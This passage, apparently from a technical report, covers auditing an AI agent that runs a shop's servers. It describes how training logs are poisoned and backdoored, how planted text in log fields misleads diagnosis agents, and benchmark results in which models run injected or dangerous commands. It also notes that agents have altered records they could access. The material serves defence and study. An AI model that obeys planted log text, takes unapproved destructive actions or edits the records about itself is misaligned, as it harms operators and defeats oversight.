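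The auditor matches by operation number because the two clocks differ. The arguments must match too, or the harness could hide an unapproved command by giving it the number of an approved one. The auditor should read a few extra minutes of both logs at the start and end of the night, so that a slow command doesn't look like a missing one.

An auditor can use a discrepancy to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove who lied. The payment restart is the serious discrepancy. If the approval service's log for that night is complete and contains no approval for the restart, and only the harness holds the credential that sent the command, the records contradict the shop's claim about March. If an employee sometimes uses the same credential, the auditor can't yet tell who restarted the service. Zhao describes a similar case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but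 the agent's signed log records three. Without another record that identifies the sender, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

The test purchase may have been invented, or the command may have failed before it reached the gateway. The shop's order database should show which. The auditor can resolve operation 5 by counting the running servers. For operation 6, a genuine retry that reached the gateway would appear twice in both logs, so the auditor needs to find out whether the second attempt reached it.

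### Where to put the second writer

Each position gives a view of different events.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy in front of the model | Prompts and replies | What the tools did, and output that never returns to the model |
| The model's provider | The same calls, out of the operator's reach | Calls to other providers, and calls it didn't store |
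| A gateway in front of the tools | Commands and their arguments | Commands sent by another route, and whether a command took effect |
| The server that acts | Processes, file changes and exit codes | Why the agent acted, and events on other machines |
| An approval service | Who approved what, and when | Whether the action followed |

For the shop's restarts, records from the gateway and the checkout server matter most, since the claim is about actions, not what the model wrote. An agent that gives advice needs a record on the model's side. When one agent delegates to another, records from one place may not be enough. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes spreading the creation of audit records across the systems involved and passing along the context that links them.

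The harness must have no way around the second writer. In the tests with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. In the shop, the servers should refuse any command that doesn't come from the gateway. Otherwise, a captured harness could restart a service directly, and the two logs would still match because neither would record the restart.

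Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their own recorder has this limit. They suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. An auditor could then check that the gateway runs a published version of its software. Someone might still steal the key used for that proof, or act through a channel outside the protected part. The proof also covers only the gateway, so the servers still have to reject commands that don't come from it.

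The second writer can lose entries too. Shaw notes that Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for enforcing access rules, keeps its decision log in memory before uploading it and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full. If the shop's gateway did this, the harness's genuine entries for the same events would look invented when the two logs were compared. The gateway in the example therefore stores each entry before it passes the command on.

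The extra record doesn't have to slow the system much or take up much more space than the records it checks. Dai and colleagues' proxy added about a millisecond to each call to the model. Their ledger took up 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept every version. Without those repeated copies, it would have taken up 1.08 times the space. Customers' data can also leak from the second copy, so Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs.

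### Collusion between the writers

Two logs that agree are weak evidence if the same people control both. In Zhao's example, other teams at the firm run the mail gateway and the permission server. This separation protects against a faulty agent or a dishonest agent team, but an executive above all the teams could order each of them to leave out the same event. A customer suing the firm needs at least one log written outside the firm's control.

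The model's provider can be that writer. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and all were identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 percent of the calls. Also, when an AI company runs agents on its own models, it is the provider, so the copies don't come from an outside party.

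The operator can hide an event only if everyone who recorded it cooperates. Adding writers therefore helps only if they see the event and answer to different owners. If the shop and the hosting company agreed to erase the restart of the payment service, the bank that processes the payments might still have a record of its connection dropping at 02:31. Frequent checkpoints of the gateway's log, cosigned by outside witnesses, also make collusion harder, because the hosting company would have to agree to the omission before the next checkpoint, probably before anyone knew that the restart would cause a dispute.

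### Keeping agents away from their records

AI agents have altered records they had access to. A post listed in METR's *Updates* (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models) argues that tools for observing agents should count as security-critical infrastructure. An agent should therefore have no write access to the records about it, including the second writer's ledger and the backups. It should also be unable to change the software and settings that produce these records, because an agent that can switch off logging can keep events out of them without editing anything.

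A harness that writes its own log can't follow the rule completely, but the shop can limit the damage. The model's tools should run under an account that can't open the log file. The harness should send its entries to a separate program that only appends them to the log and marks each one as coming from the harness. Dai and colleagues enforced this in their database by giving the harness and the second writer separate accounts. When they tried to add an entry in the second writer's name from the harness's account, the database refused it.

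## Protecting models that are trained on the log

An agent that can't change its log can still learn the wrong things from it, because customers' requests produce many of the entries used in nightly retraining.

Suppose the model learns from the log how often a restart cures a memory alert. If its estimate is 70 percent or lower, the agent asks the engineer before it restarts the checkout. If the estimate is higher, the agent restarts first and reports afterwards. Last month there were 40 genuine alerts, and a restart helped in 20 of them, so the estimate is 50 percent. An attacker now causes 60 more alerts by flooding the checkout with requests, and stops each flood just after the restart that the engineer approves. The next estimate is

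$$\frac{20 + 60}{40 + 60} = 80\%$$

From then on, the attacker can empty every customer's basket with a single flood, and the agent won't ask anyone first. The same entries push a neural network in the same direction, although it doesn't count this simply. Each training step raises the probability that the network assigns to the recorded outcome.

Every entry in this example is true. Replayed entries can have a similar effect. If one successful restart gets into the log 30 extra times, the estimate becomes 50 out of 70, or 71 percent. A false order can also distort the estimate, if the log shows a recovery after a restart when the recovery really came first. The training pipeline should therefore count each operation number only once and leave out examples whose order it can't establish.

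### What the attacker wants from the model

Some attacks aim to make the model work badly in general. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A third kind slowly changes what a detector classifies as normal.

| Aim | What the attacker adds to the shop's log | What a test on ordinary records shows |
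|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | Alerts with misleading causes | More mistakes |
| Plant a trigger | Attacks from an oddly named browser, which somebody has labelled harmless | Nothing unusual |
| Move the idea of normal | Traffic that grows a little every day | Nothing unusual, if the test records are recent too |

In 2009 Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues studied a slow attack on detectors that learn a network's normal traffic. The attacker adds slightly more traffic each week, so each retrained detector tolerates slightly more than the last, until one accepts an attack that the first would have flagged. They called this boiling-frog poisoning.

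The speed of this attack depends on how many past days the detector uses to define normal traffic. Suppose the shop's detector raises an alarm when a day's peak traffic is more than 10 percent above normal. If "normal" means yesterday's peak, an attacker can double the accepted traffic in eight days without an alarm. If it means the average peak over the last seven days, doubling takes 27 days. The shop could also compare each day with a fixed reference from six months ago, which would reveal the drift. But business growth would set off the same alarm, so somebody would have to work out whether the cause was growth or an attack.

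### How many poisoned records are enough

A few false records may still corrupt a model when they are mixed with millions of honest ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger models were trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

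The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 percent of the time.

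The number 250 applies to documents of about 1,700 word fragments that teach a crude behavior, so it may not hold for log entries, which are much shorter. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. In one set of fine-tuning runs, it rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was cut to a sixteenth. For logs, an operator should still count the records an attacker could insert, rather than the percentage of the training data they would make up.

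The position of the poisoned examples in the training data also mattered. Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

| Position of the poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly | The most effective |
| All at the end, constant learning rate | Similarly effective with 100 or more examples |
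| All at the end, learning rate falling towards zero | Ineffective |
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective, because later clean training removed the backdoor |

In one comparison that doesn't fit this pattern, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this result.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the original training of an existing model, and in that experiment clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. They started from three different points in the training, and each time the model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, regardless of how much clean text it had already been trained on.

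For the shop, this suggests that an attacker who can add a few records every night is more dangerous than one who adds many on a single night. Training on clean records from later nights may gradually remove a backdoor planted on a single night, but the operator can't count on it.

It is less clear whether such backdoors survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, so the defender in effect knew which behavior to remove. In some earlier experiments that Souly and colleagues cite, backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. In others, safety training removed most of the backdoors that unlocked harmful answers.

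### Changing a source before or after the snapshot

An attacker who knows when training data will be collected may need access to a source for only a few minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this weakness in Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live pages and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied.

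English Wikipedia makes these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copy the articles in order of ID number, at nearly the same speed every time. Wikipedia also publishes live statistics on each snapshot's progress. An attacker can therefore predict to the minute when a program will copy a given article, and edit the article just before. Volunteers will undo the edit, but the false text stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

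The shop's retraining run at 03:00 has the same weakness. If an attacker causes a burst of misleading events at 02:50 and the engineer doesn't mark them as an attack until 09:00, a model trained on those events will already have been in use for hours.

The second attack changes a source after the dataset's maker has looked at it. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. Later users download whatever those addresses serve at the time. Domains expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, for $60. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maker and the later user see different data under the same name, as two readers of a log do in a split-view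 attack.

Even a new list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, 0.1 percent of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 percent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as they intended in 60 percent of cases. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

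Six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which use hashes of the content so that a user can reject anything that has changed. Carlini and colleagues also added support for these checks to the most popular download program and told Wikipedia about the timing weakness. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no such hashes. Hashes also don't help if nobody checks them. Two older datasets of faces had always included hashes or added them early, but nearly all the available download programs ignored them.

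A log can have the same gap. To save space, an entry may contain only a pointer to a long request trace in another store. If the training run follows that pointer weeks later, it reads whatever the store contains by then, and the log's seal still verifies even if the trace has changed. The entry should therefore also contain a hash of the trace, and the training run should check the trace against it.

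### Poisoned replay buffers

A model that retrains only on new events tends to forget what it learned from old ones. To prevent this, engineers often keep a replay buffer, a store of past examples that they mix into each new round of training. (The name is unrelated to replay attacks.) The buffer is a good target for attackers because one change to it affects every later round.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of network attacks in four rounds, each with new types of traffic. Without a buffer of past examples, the detector's final accuracy was 0.5 percent, because it had forgotten everything but the last round. A buffer with 10 percent of those examples raised this to 99.94 percent.

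They then tested two attackers who could write to the buffer but not to the model. One gave every stored example a wrong label. The other planted a backdoor by adding an unusual timing pattern to some stored examples and labelling them harmless.

| Attack | Share of past examples in the buffer | Accuracy | Average score over the types of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not poisoned | 99.95% | 0.996 |
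| All labels wrong | 1% | 0.53% | 0.207 |
| Backdoor | 1% | 99.92% | 0.968 |
| Backdoor | 10% | 97.76% | 0.893 |

The first attack was less efficient than it sounds, because the "1 percent" is the size of the buffer and the attacker falsified all of it. The result was about as bad as having no buffer, and any operator would notice it at once.

The backdoor is more worrying. In six of nine measurements, between 95 and 100 percent of attacks with the timing pattern passed as harmless. The other three exceeded 100 percent because, Ariffin and colleagues explain, their estimate included errors that the newly planted examples did not cause, so we can't conclude much from them. With the small buffer, overall accuracy barely changed. The average that gives each type of traffic equal weight fell more clearly, and an operator watching it might have investigated.

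Both attacks altered examples after the system had stored them. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the buffer's integrity, looking for unusual contents and periodically rechecking labels and features. In the shop, the pipeline could check each stored example against the sealed log before every round and recompute its features from the original entries. These checks work only if the log also records who assigned each label, and they would not remove examples that were misleading from the start.

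An attacker can also exploit the rule that selects new examples for training. Some malware detectors are paired with a drift detector, a program that looks for files unlike those in the training data. Analysts label the most unusual files, and both programs retrain on them. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, consider an attacker who uploads harmless programs with a trigger added. The analysts correctly label them harmless, and the malware detector may learn to associate the trigger with harmless software.

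This attack is harder than editing a buffer, because the poisoned files must look unusual enough for the drift detector to select them, while the malware that later uses the trigger must look ordinary enough to avoid the analysts. Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that fool the malware detector work poorly against the drift detector. File formats also limit the attacker. In one of their two datasets, only 17 of 2,381 features can change without breaking the program. Their experiments assume that every file added in retraining comes from the attacker, which would rarely be true.

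### Harm from order alone

A training run can go wrong even if every record is genuine and correctly labelled. Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest), moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this with the next batch. The method assumes that the batches come in random order.

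Take a model with one parameter, $\theta$, and two batches with the losses (measures of error)

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_B = 2(\theta + 1)^2$$

Their gradients are $\theta - 1$ and $4(\theta + 1)$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a step size of $\eta = 0.1$.

| Order | After the first batch | After the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $0 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.10$ | $0.10 - 0.1 \times 4.4 = -0.34$ |
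| B, then A | $0 - 0.1 \times 4 = -0.40$ | $-0.40 - 0.1 \times (-1.4) = -0.26$ |

The results differ because the first step changes $\theta$, and the second gradient depends on where $\theta$ is by then. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write this out for $N$ batches:

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + \dots$$

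Here $g_j$ is the gradient of batch $j$ at the starting point, and $H_j$ is the second derivative, which measures how fast that gradient changes. The first sum is the same in any order, and in the example it contributes $-0.1 \times (-1 + 4) = -0.30$. The second sum pairs each batch with those before it, so it depends on the order. If A comes first, it contributes $0.01 \times 4 \times (-1) = -0.04$, for a total of $-0.34$. If B comes first, it contributes $0.01 \times 1 \times 4 = +0.04$, for a total of $-0.26$.

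Even a difference of 0.08 doesn't average out if the order never changes. Repeating A then B takes $\theta$ to about $-0.74$ at the end of each pass, and repeating B then A takes it to about $-0.57$. The combined loss is lowest at $\theta = -0.60$.

Shumailov and colleagues turned this into an attack. Their attacker controls some part of the path from the stored data to the model, such as the disk, the operating system or the program that loads the batches. The attacker doesn't need to see the model. Instead, they train a smaller model alongside it on the same batches, use that to estimate which examples are easy and which are hard, and sort the data accordingly. Some attacks changed only the order of whole batches, while others regrouped the examples, so that one batch might contain only easy ones.

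The table gives the lowest test accuracy among four ways of sorting, with batches of 32 examples.

| Dataset | Random order | Batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images in 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5% | 18.0% |
| AG News (news stories by topic) | 90.9% | 90.4% | 56.5% |

The image models usually performed even worse than the last column shows. Each figure is a model's best result during training, and the image models reached theirs in the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting examples. In nearly every later pass, they did little better than guessing.

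Making new random batches for every pass almost removed the harm from reordering. On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy shrank from about 12 percentage points to at most 1.1. But it did not stop the attacker from regrouping examples, which still lowered accuracy by at least 55 points.

An attacker who can also repeat or omit examples can plant a backdoor with clean data, by choosing ordinary images whose combined gradient resembles that of poisoned ones. With full access to the model, this backdoor worked on an average of 91 percent of test images, compared with more than 99 percent when the model was trained on poisoned images. The 91 percent result depended on a bold, flag-like trigger, and the best average with a pattern of nine white lines was 34 percent.

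A newer experiment found much less damage. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put 100 carefully chosen examples at the front of a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits. After five passes, accuracy was 95.04 percent instead of 95.93. Even this small loss is uncertain, because they ran each condition only once. Arranging 20 examples lowered accuracy by 0.54 points, while arranging 50 lowered it by only 0.26, which suggests that chance played a part.

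The two papers' results are compatible. Li and colleagues arranged only one example in 600, while Shumailov and colleagues' attacker sorted the whole training set in every pass after the first. An attacker with brief access can probably do little by changing the order alone, but one who controls the data loader can ruin the model. In Li and colleagues' newer experiment, adding false records was more effective than reordering. When they added 200 artificial images to the same digits, accuracy mostly fell to 86 to 88 percent, even though the training program shuffled them.

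If a pipeline trains on log entries in the order they appear, anyone who can reorder the log can also choose the order of training. Shuffling the entries before training prevents this, but then the operator has to trust the program that shuffles them.

### Fixing the data and the batch order in advance

Before training starts, the shop can list its training examples with their hashes and have outside witnesses cosign the root of that list. Nobody can then change an example unnoticed between collection and training, and an investigator can later find out exactly what a model learned from. The list requires few resources, but the shop has to keep the data as long as it wants to be able to check them, which may conflict with a customer's right to have data erased.

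Hash checks discard more usable data when the data are hosted elsewhere, because they also reject harmless changes. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again in August 2022, they found that 183 million images had changed since its release. They looked at a few thousand of the domains involved, and none appeared malicious. Rejecting every changed image would have removed almost half the dataset. Comparing images by appearance would allow harmless changes such as resizing, but an attacker can design an image to pass such a comparison.

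To defend against last-minute changes, Carlini and colleagues suggest taking snapshots in random order or holding back new content until moderators have had time to undo bad edits. The shop could wait a week before training on an entry, which leaves time to compare the log with the gateway's and mark known attacks, but the model would always be a week behind. A company like Cursor, which can deploy a newly trained model every five hours, would lose the benefit of such frequent updates. A delay also doesn't stop slow poisoning that nobody notices within the week.

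The limit on how many examples one source may contribute should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. In a million examples, a limit of 0.1 percent still allows 1,000 from one attacker, four times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed in their larger models. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 25 accounts to contribute 250 examples. That may be easy if accounts are free, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the shop can tell customers apart. The limit also discards genuine data from the busiest customers.

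Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. One way is to derive the order from a seed, a starting value from which a shuffling program produces the same order every time:

1. The pipeline fixes the list of examples, and witnesses cosign a checkpoint with its root, $M$.
2. The pipeline waits for the next value, $R$, from a public source of random numbers such as NIST's beacon.
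3. For each pass $e$ through the data, it computes the seed $s_e = H(M \,\|\, R \,\|\, e)$ and shuffles the examples with a published program.
4. It logs the hash of every batch it trains on.
5. An auditor repeats the shuffle and compares the batches with the logged hashes.

Including $R$ in the seed prevents anyone from trying thousands of seeds and keeping one that gives a harmful order, because $R$ did not exist when the list became final. If the operator only chose a seed and published its hash before training, they could still run this search before publishing.

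The scheme adds about a minute of waiting and one hash per batch. It also rules out training methods that choose the next examples according to the model's progress, unless the auditor can repeat those choices. A compromised data loader could still log the correct batches while feeding the model different ones. To detect that, an auditor would have to repeat part of the training and compare the resulting models. This takes a lot of compute, and repeated training rarely gives exactly the same numbers on different hardware.

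### Voting by models of different ages

Unlike the measures above, the defence proposed in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the damage even if an attacker gets many false records into the training set, as long as the attack is recent or short. Wang and Feizi point out that an attacker can often add more records easily, but can't start an attack in the past.

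Temporal aggregation gives each record a birth date, which is the time it became available. At the end of every period, the operator trains one new model on data from the last $n$ periods. The latest $k$ models vote on each prediction.

Suppose the shop trains one model a month on that month's data ($n = 1$), and the 24 most recent models vote on whether an alert needs a restart. Without an attack, 20 would vote no and four would vote yes. An attack that began within the last seven months can change at most seven of these models, however many records the attacker adds or removes. Even if all seven switch from no to yes, the vote is 13 to 11 and the answer is still no. An attack that began eight months ago could produce a tie.

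Any earlier attack that lasted seven months or less also cannot change the outcome of the same vote. If each model instead learns from $n = 3$ months of data, every poisoned month affects three models. An attack that lasts $\tau$ months can then change $\tau + n - 1 = \tau + 2$ models, so the guarantee covers only attacks of up to five months.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month got 54 percent right. With $n = 1$ and $k = 24$, accuracy was slightly lower. For a sizable share of the headlines, the prediction was certain to stay correct under attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

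Training takes little extra computation, because the operator trains one model per period anyway and keeps the old ones. Prediction takes more, since all 24 models have to run. Wang and Feizi reduce the computation needed for prediction by having the models share one large network that processes the text, with a small separate part for each month.

The greater drawback is that the vote adapts slowly, because it can't distinguish false new data from a real change. If a software update means that restarts now do harm, and the older models all still recommend them, the shop may need 13 new monthly models before the vote changes. Training every week would reduce this to 13 weeks, but it would also reduce the protection from seven months to seven weeks. Old data can also make models less accurate. For world news, accuracy was 59 percent with one month of training data and 26 percent with twelve.

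### Forged dates

The guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to set records' birth dates. If an attacker who starts today can add records dated to each of the last 24 months, all 24 monthly models can change when the shop retrains them. The attack then appears to have begun two years ago. Keeping the old models unchanged protects them from backdated records, but only until the shop retrains them, for example after fixing a software fault.

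The attacker could also give records future dates, so that they enter the training data one month at a time after the attacker has lost access. Wang and Feizi note that an attacker can also block genuine records and submit them later, which changes their birth dates without forging anything.

For these reasons, the shop should not take a birth date from the record itself. Wang and Feizi suggest using the time the operator first saw the record, which works if the operator's clock and log are sound. A trusted timestamp or a cosigned checkpoint is better, because nobody can obtain one for a month that has already ended. The pipeline would then assign each record to the month of the first checkpoint that includes it, and never add records to earlier months.

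Unlike the news headlines, an AI-managed system's log comes largely from the agent's own actions. If a poisoned model starts restarting the checkout too often, those restarts and their effects go into the log under their true dates, even after the attacker has left. The attack can therefore keep affecting new data after it ends, and the guarantee doesn't cover it for as long as the simple count suggests. The shop could reduce this by leaving out examples that resulted from the agent's own decisions, but the agent needs those examples to learn whether its actions work.

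### Guarantees against attackers who react

Bose, Lessard and colleagues point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) that Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons a fixed dataset in one go, whereas a real attacker could watch how the model changes after each update and choose the next false record accordingly. They calculate a limit on the average long-run damage such an attacker can do, assuming that each new record has a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of coming from the attacker and that the attacker must choose values from a limited range.

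A model that only estimates an average shows why a limit exists. Let $\theta_t$ be the shop's estimate of normal memory use, $z_t$ the next reading and $\eta$ the step size:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\, z_t$$

Suppose honest readings average 40 percent, the attacker controls one reading in twenty, and no reading can exceed 100 percent. However cleverly the attacker reacts, the long-run average of the estimate can't go above

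$$0.95 \times 40 + 0.05 \times 100 = 43$$

An attacker who controlled half the readings could push it to 70. The guarantee is therefore useful only if something else, such as a limit on the number of readings from each source, keeps the attacker's share small.

For more complex cases, Bose and colleagues treat the attack as a game in which the attacker sees the current model before each move. They compute an upper bound on the attacker's average gain, which the operator can use to decide how strongly to restrain the model, for example by adding random noise to each update. More restraint limits the attacker but also makes the model less accurate when nobody is attacking.

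So far, Bose and colleagues have worked out this kind of bound only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a weighted sum of the inputs. The shop could use it for a simple memory alarm. Nobody can yet compute such a bound for the language model that runs the shop's agent.

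## Protecting language models that read the log

Log entries can also mislead the shop's language model without any retraining, because the agent reads them whenever it investigates an alert, and strangers write parts of them. Whoever sends the shop a request chooses the web address, the user name and the string that identifies the browser. If the request fails, the web server usually copies these into an error entry, and an accurate log keeps them unchanged. The entry can have a valid signature, the correct time and a matching entry in the gateway's log, and still contain a sentence that an attacker wrote for the model to read.

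In log forging, a form of log injection older than language models, the attacker breaks the log's format. A user name might contain a line break followed by text that looks like a new entry, so an engineer reading the file sees an approval that nobody gave. Other variants cut an entry short or insert control characters that disrupt the program parsing the log. A logger can prevent these attacks by escaping such characters (writing them as visible symbols) or by storing each field separately.

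Neither measure helps much when a language model reads the log. The operator's instructions and the log entries reach the model as one text, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are evidence. The attacker's sentence can stay inside the user-name field, follow the log format and still influence the model. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

### A plausible false diagnosis

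Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose and repair servers. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.) Their attacker has no account on the system and doesn't know which model it uses. The attack takes four steps:

1. A crawler lists the pages and forms that the public can reach.
2. A second program sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can change, and also asks for pages that don't exist. Programs tend to log errors in detail, so some of the text ends up in the telemetry.
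3. The errors trigger an alert, which activates the agent.
4. The agent looks for the cause of the errors and reads the attacker's text.

The text gives a believable cause for the errors that the attacker has just produced, and a repair that fits that cause. The repair leaves the system open to attack, for example by adding a software source that the attacker controls, returning to a version with a known security hole, or weakening a security setting. The agent is already looking for a cause and a repair, so the attacker never tells it to abandon its task.

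Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90 percent of the 180 trials. A second language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes in its judgments.

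The attack succeeded least often against the hotel site, at 82 percent, because the attacker could only get web addresses into its telemetry, and URL encoding garbled the text in them. The attack succeeded in 84 percent of trials against GPT-4.1 and 96 percent against the older GPT-4o.

Pasquini and colleagues tried ten common prompt injections, most of which tell the model to ignore its instructions or play a role. They ran each three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and all of them failed. In about half of these runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. But of the three prompt injection detectors they tested, two missed every false diagnosis and the third caught only 15 percent.

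In one run, the agent added the web server's exact version number to the false diagnosis, although the attacker had not supplied it. This correct detail would make the rest of the diagnosis more convincing to an engineer who had to approve the repair.

### Replacing the attacker's text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which uses the fixed structure of telemetry. A program writes most of its log entries from templates, so the operator can find out in advance which parts an outsider can fill in.

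1. Before the agent goes into service, the crawler and the request program from the attack send a harmless marker word to every field they can reach.
2. AIOpsShield searches the telemetry for the marker. Any field that contains it is open to outsiders.
3. A language model writes a pattern that recognises each such entry and picks out the open fields. A program checks that the pattern works.
4. In operation, a filter between the telemetry and the agent replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12".

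The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still trace forty errors to one user. The original text stays in the log for people to read.

None of the attacks succeeded with the filter in place, but the same programs found the fields for the defence and then attacked them, so the test could not reveal a field that they had missed. An operator can add fields using its knowledge of the source code, which an attacker usually lacks. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may contain errors, that some telemetry may have no regular structure, and that the filter doesn't help if the attacker gets a malicious tool into the agent's toolbox.

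To test whether the filter hinders normal work, the researchers gave an agent 12 repair and diagnosis tasks three times each, without any attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 of 36 with it. But the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what customers type. If an apostrophe in a customer's name crashed the shop's checkout, the filter's label would hide the cause. The filter could reduce this problem by adding facts about the hidden text, such as its length and whether it contains unusual characters, and the agent could ask an engineer to look at the original.

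### Classifying and summarising

Some models only advise the people who watch for intruders. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o mini in this role with four kinds of planted text: orders to ignore instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and text that looks encoded. They combined these with three tasks and four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions. In each condition, 120 of the 200 synthetic log entries recorded an attack and contained planted text.

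The table shows how often the planted text succeeded, averaged over its four kinds.

| Defence | Classify the entry | Summarise it | Recommend a response | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marked, with answers limited to fixed choices | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

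These averages understate the risk because they include two kinds of text, out of four, that almost never worked. Even when the model's answers were limited to fixed choices, an attacker who used the most effective kind of text for each task succeeded 33 percent of the time at classification, 38 percent at summarising and 20 percent at recommendations.

Summarising was the most vulnerable task because the model has to choose what to include and how to phrase it. Without a defence, text that imitated the log's structure corrupted 96 percent of summaries. Pandey and Bhujang found that none of those summaries explicitly labelled the attack as benign. Instead, they left it out, played it down or said that no action was needed, so a monitor that checked only for wrong labels would have missed them.

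Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers stops it from repeating the attacker's words, but it has still read them. False claims of authority got 68 percent of attacks classified as benign without a defence, 15 percent when the fields were marked, and 33 percent when the answers were limited as well. The shop therefore can't count on a fixed list of answers to make up for text that the model shouldn't have seen.

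### Tests on newer models

Both studies used models that are now old (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024, and GPT-4.1 from April 2025). *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, some of them much newer. Each model acted as a debugging agent that could run commands, and read each of 32 planted texts in Amazon cloud logs and reports five times. The table shows six of the eight models.

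| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 72% |

Noticing an attack didn't always prevent harm. Gemini sometimes removed a suspicious address from the planted command and then ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Sonnet never ran a planted command, but in 19 percent of trials it ran a dangerous command of its own.

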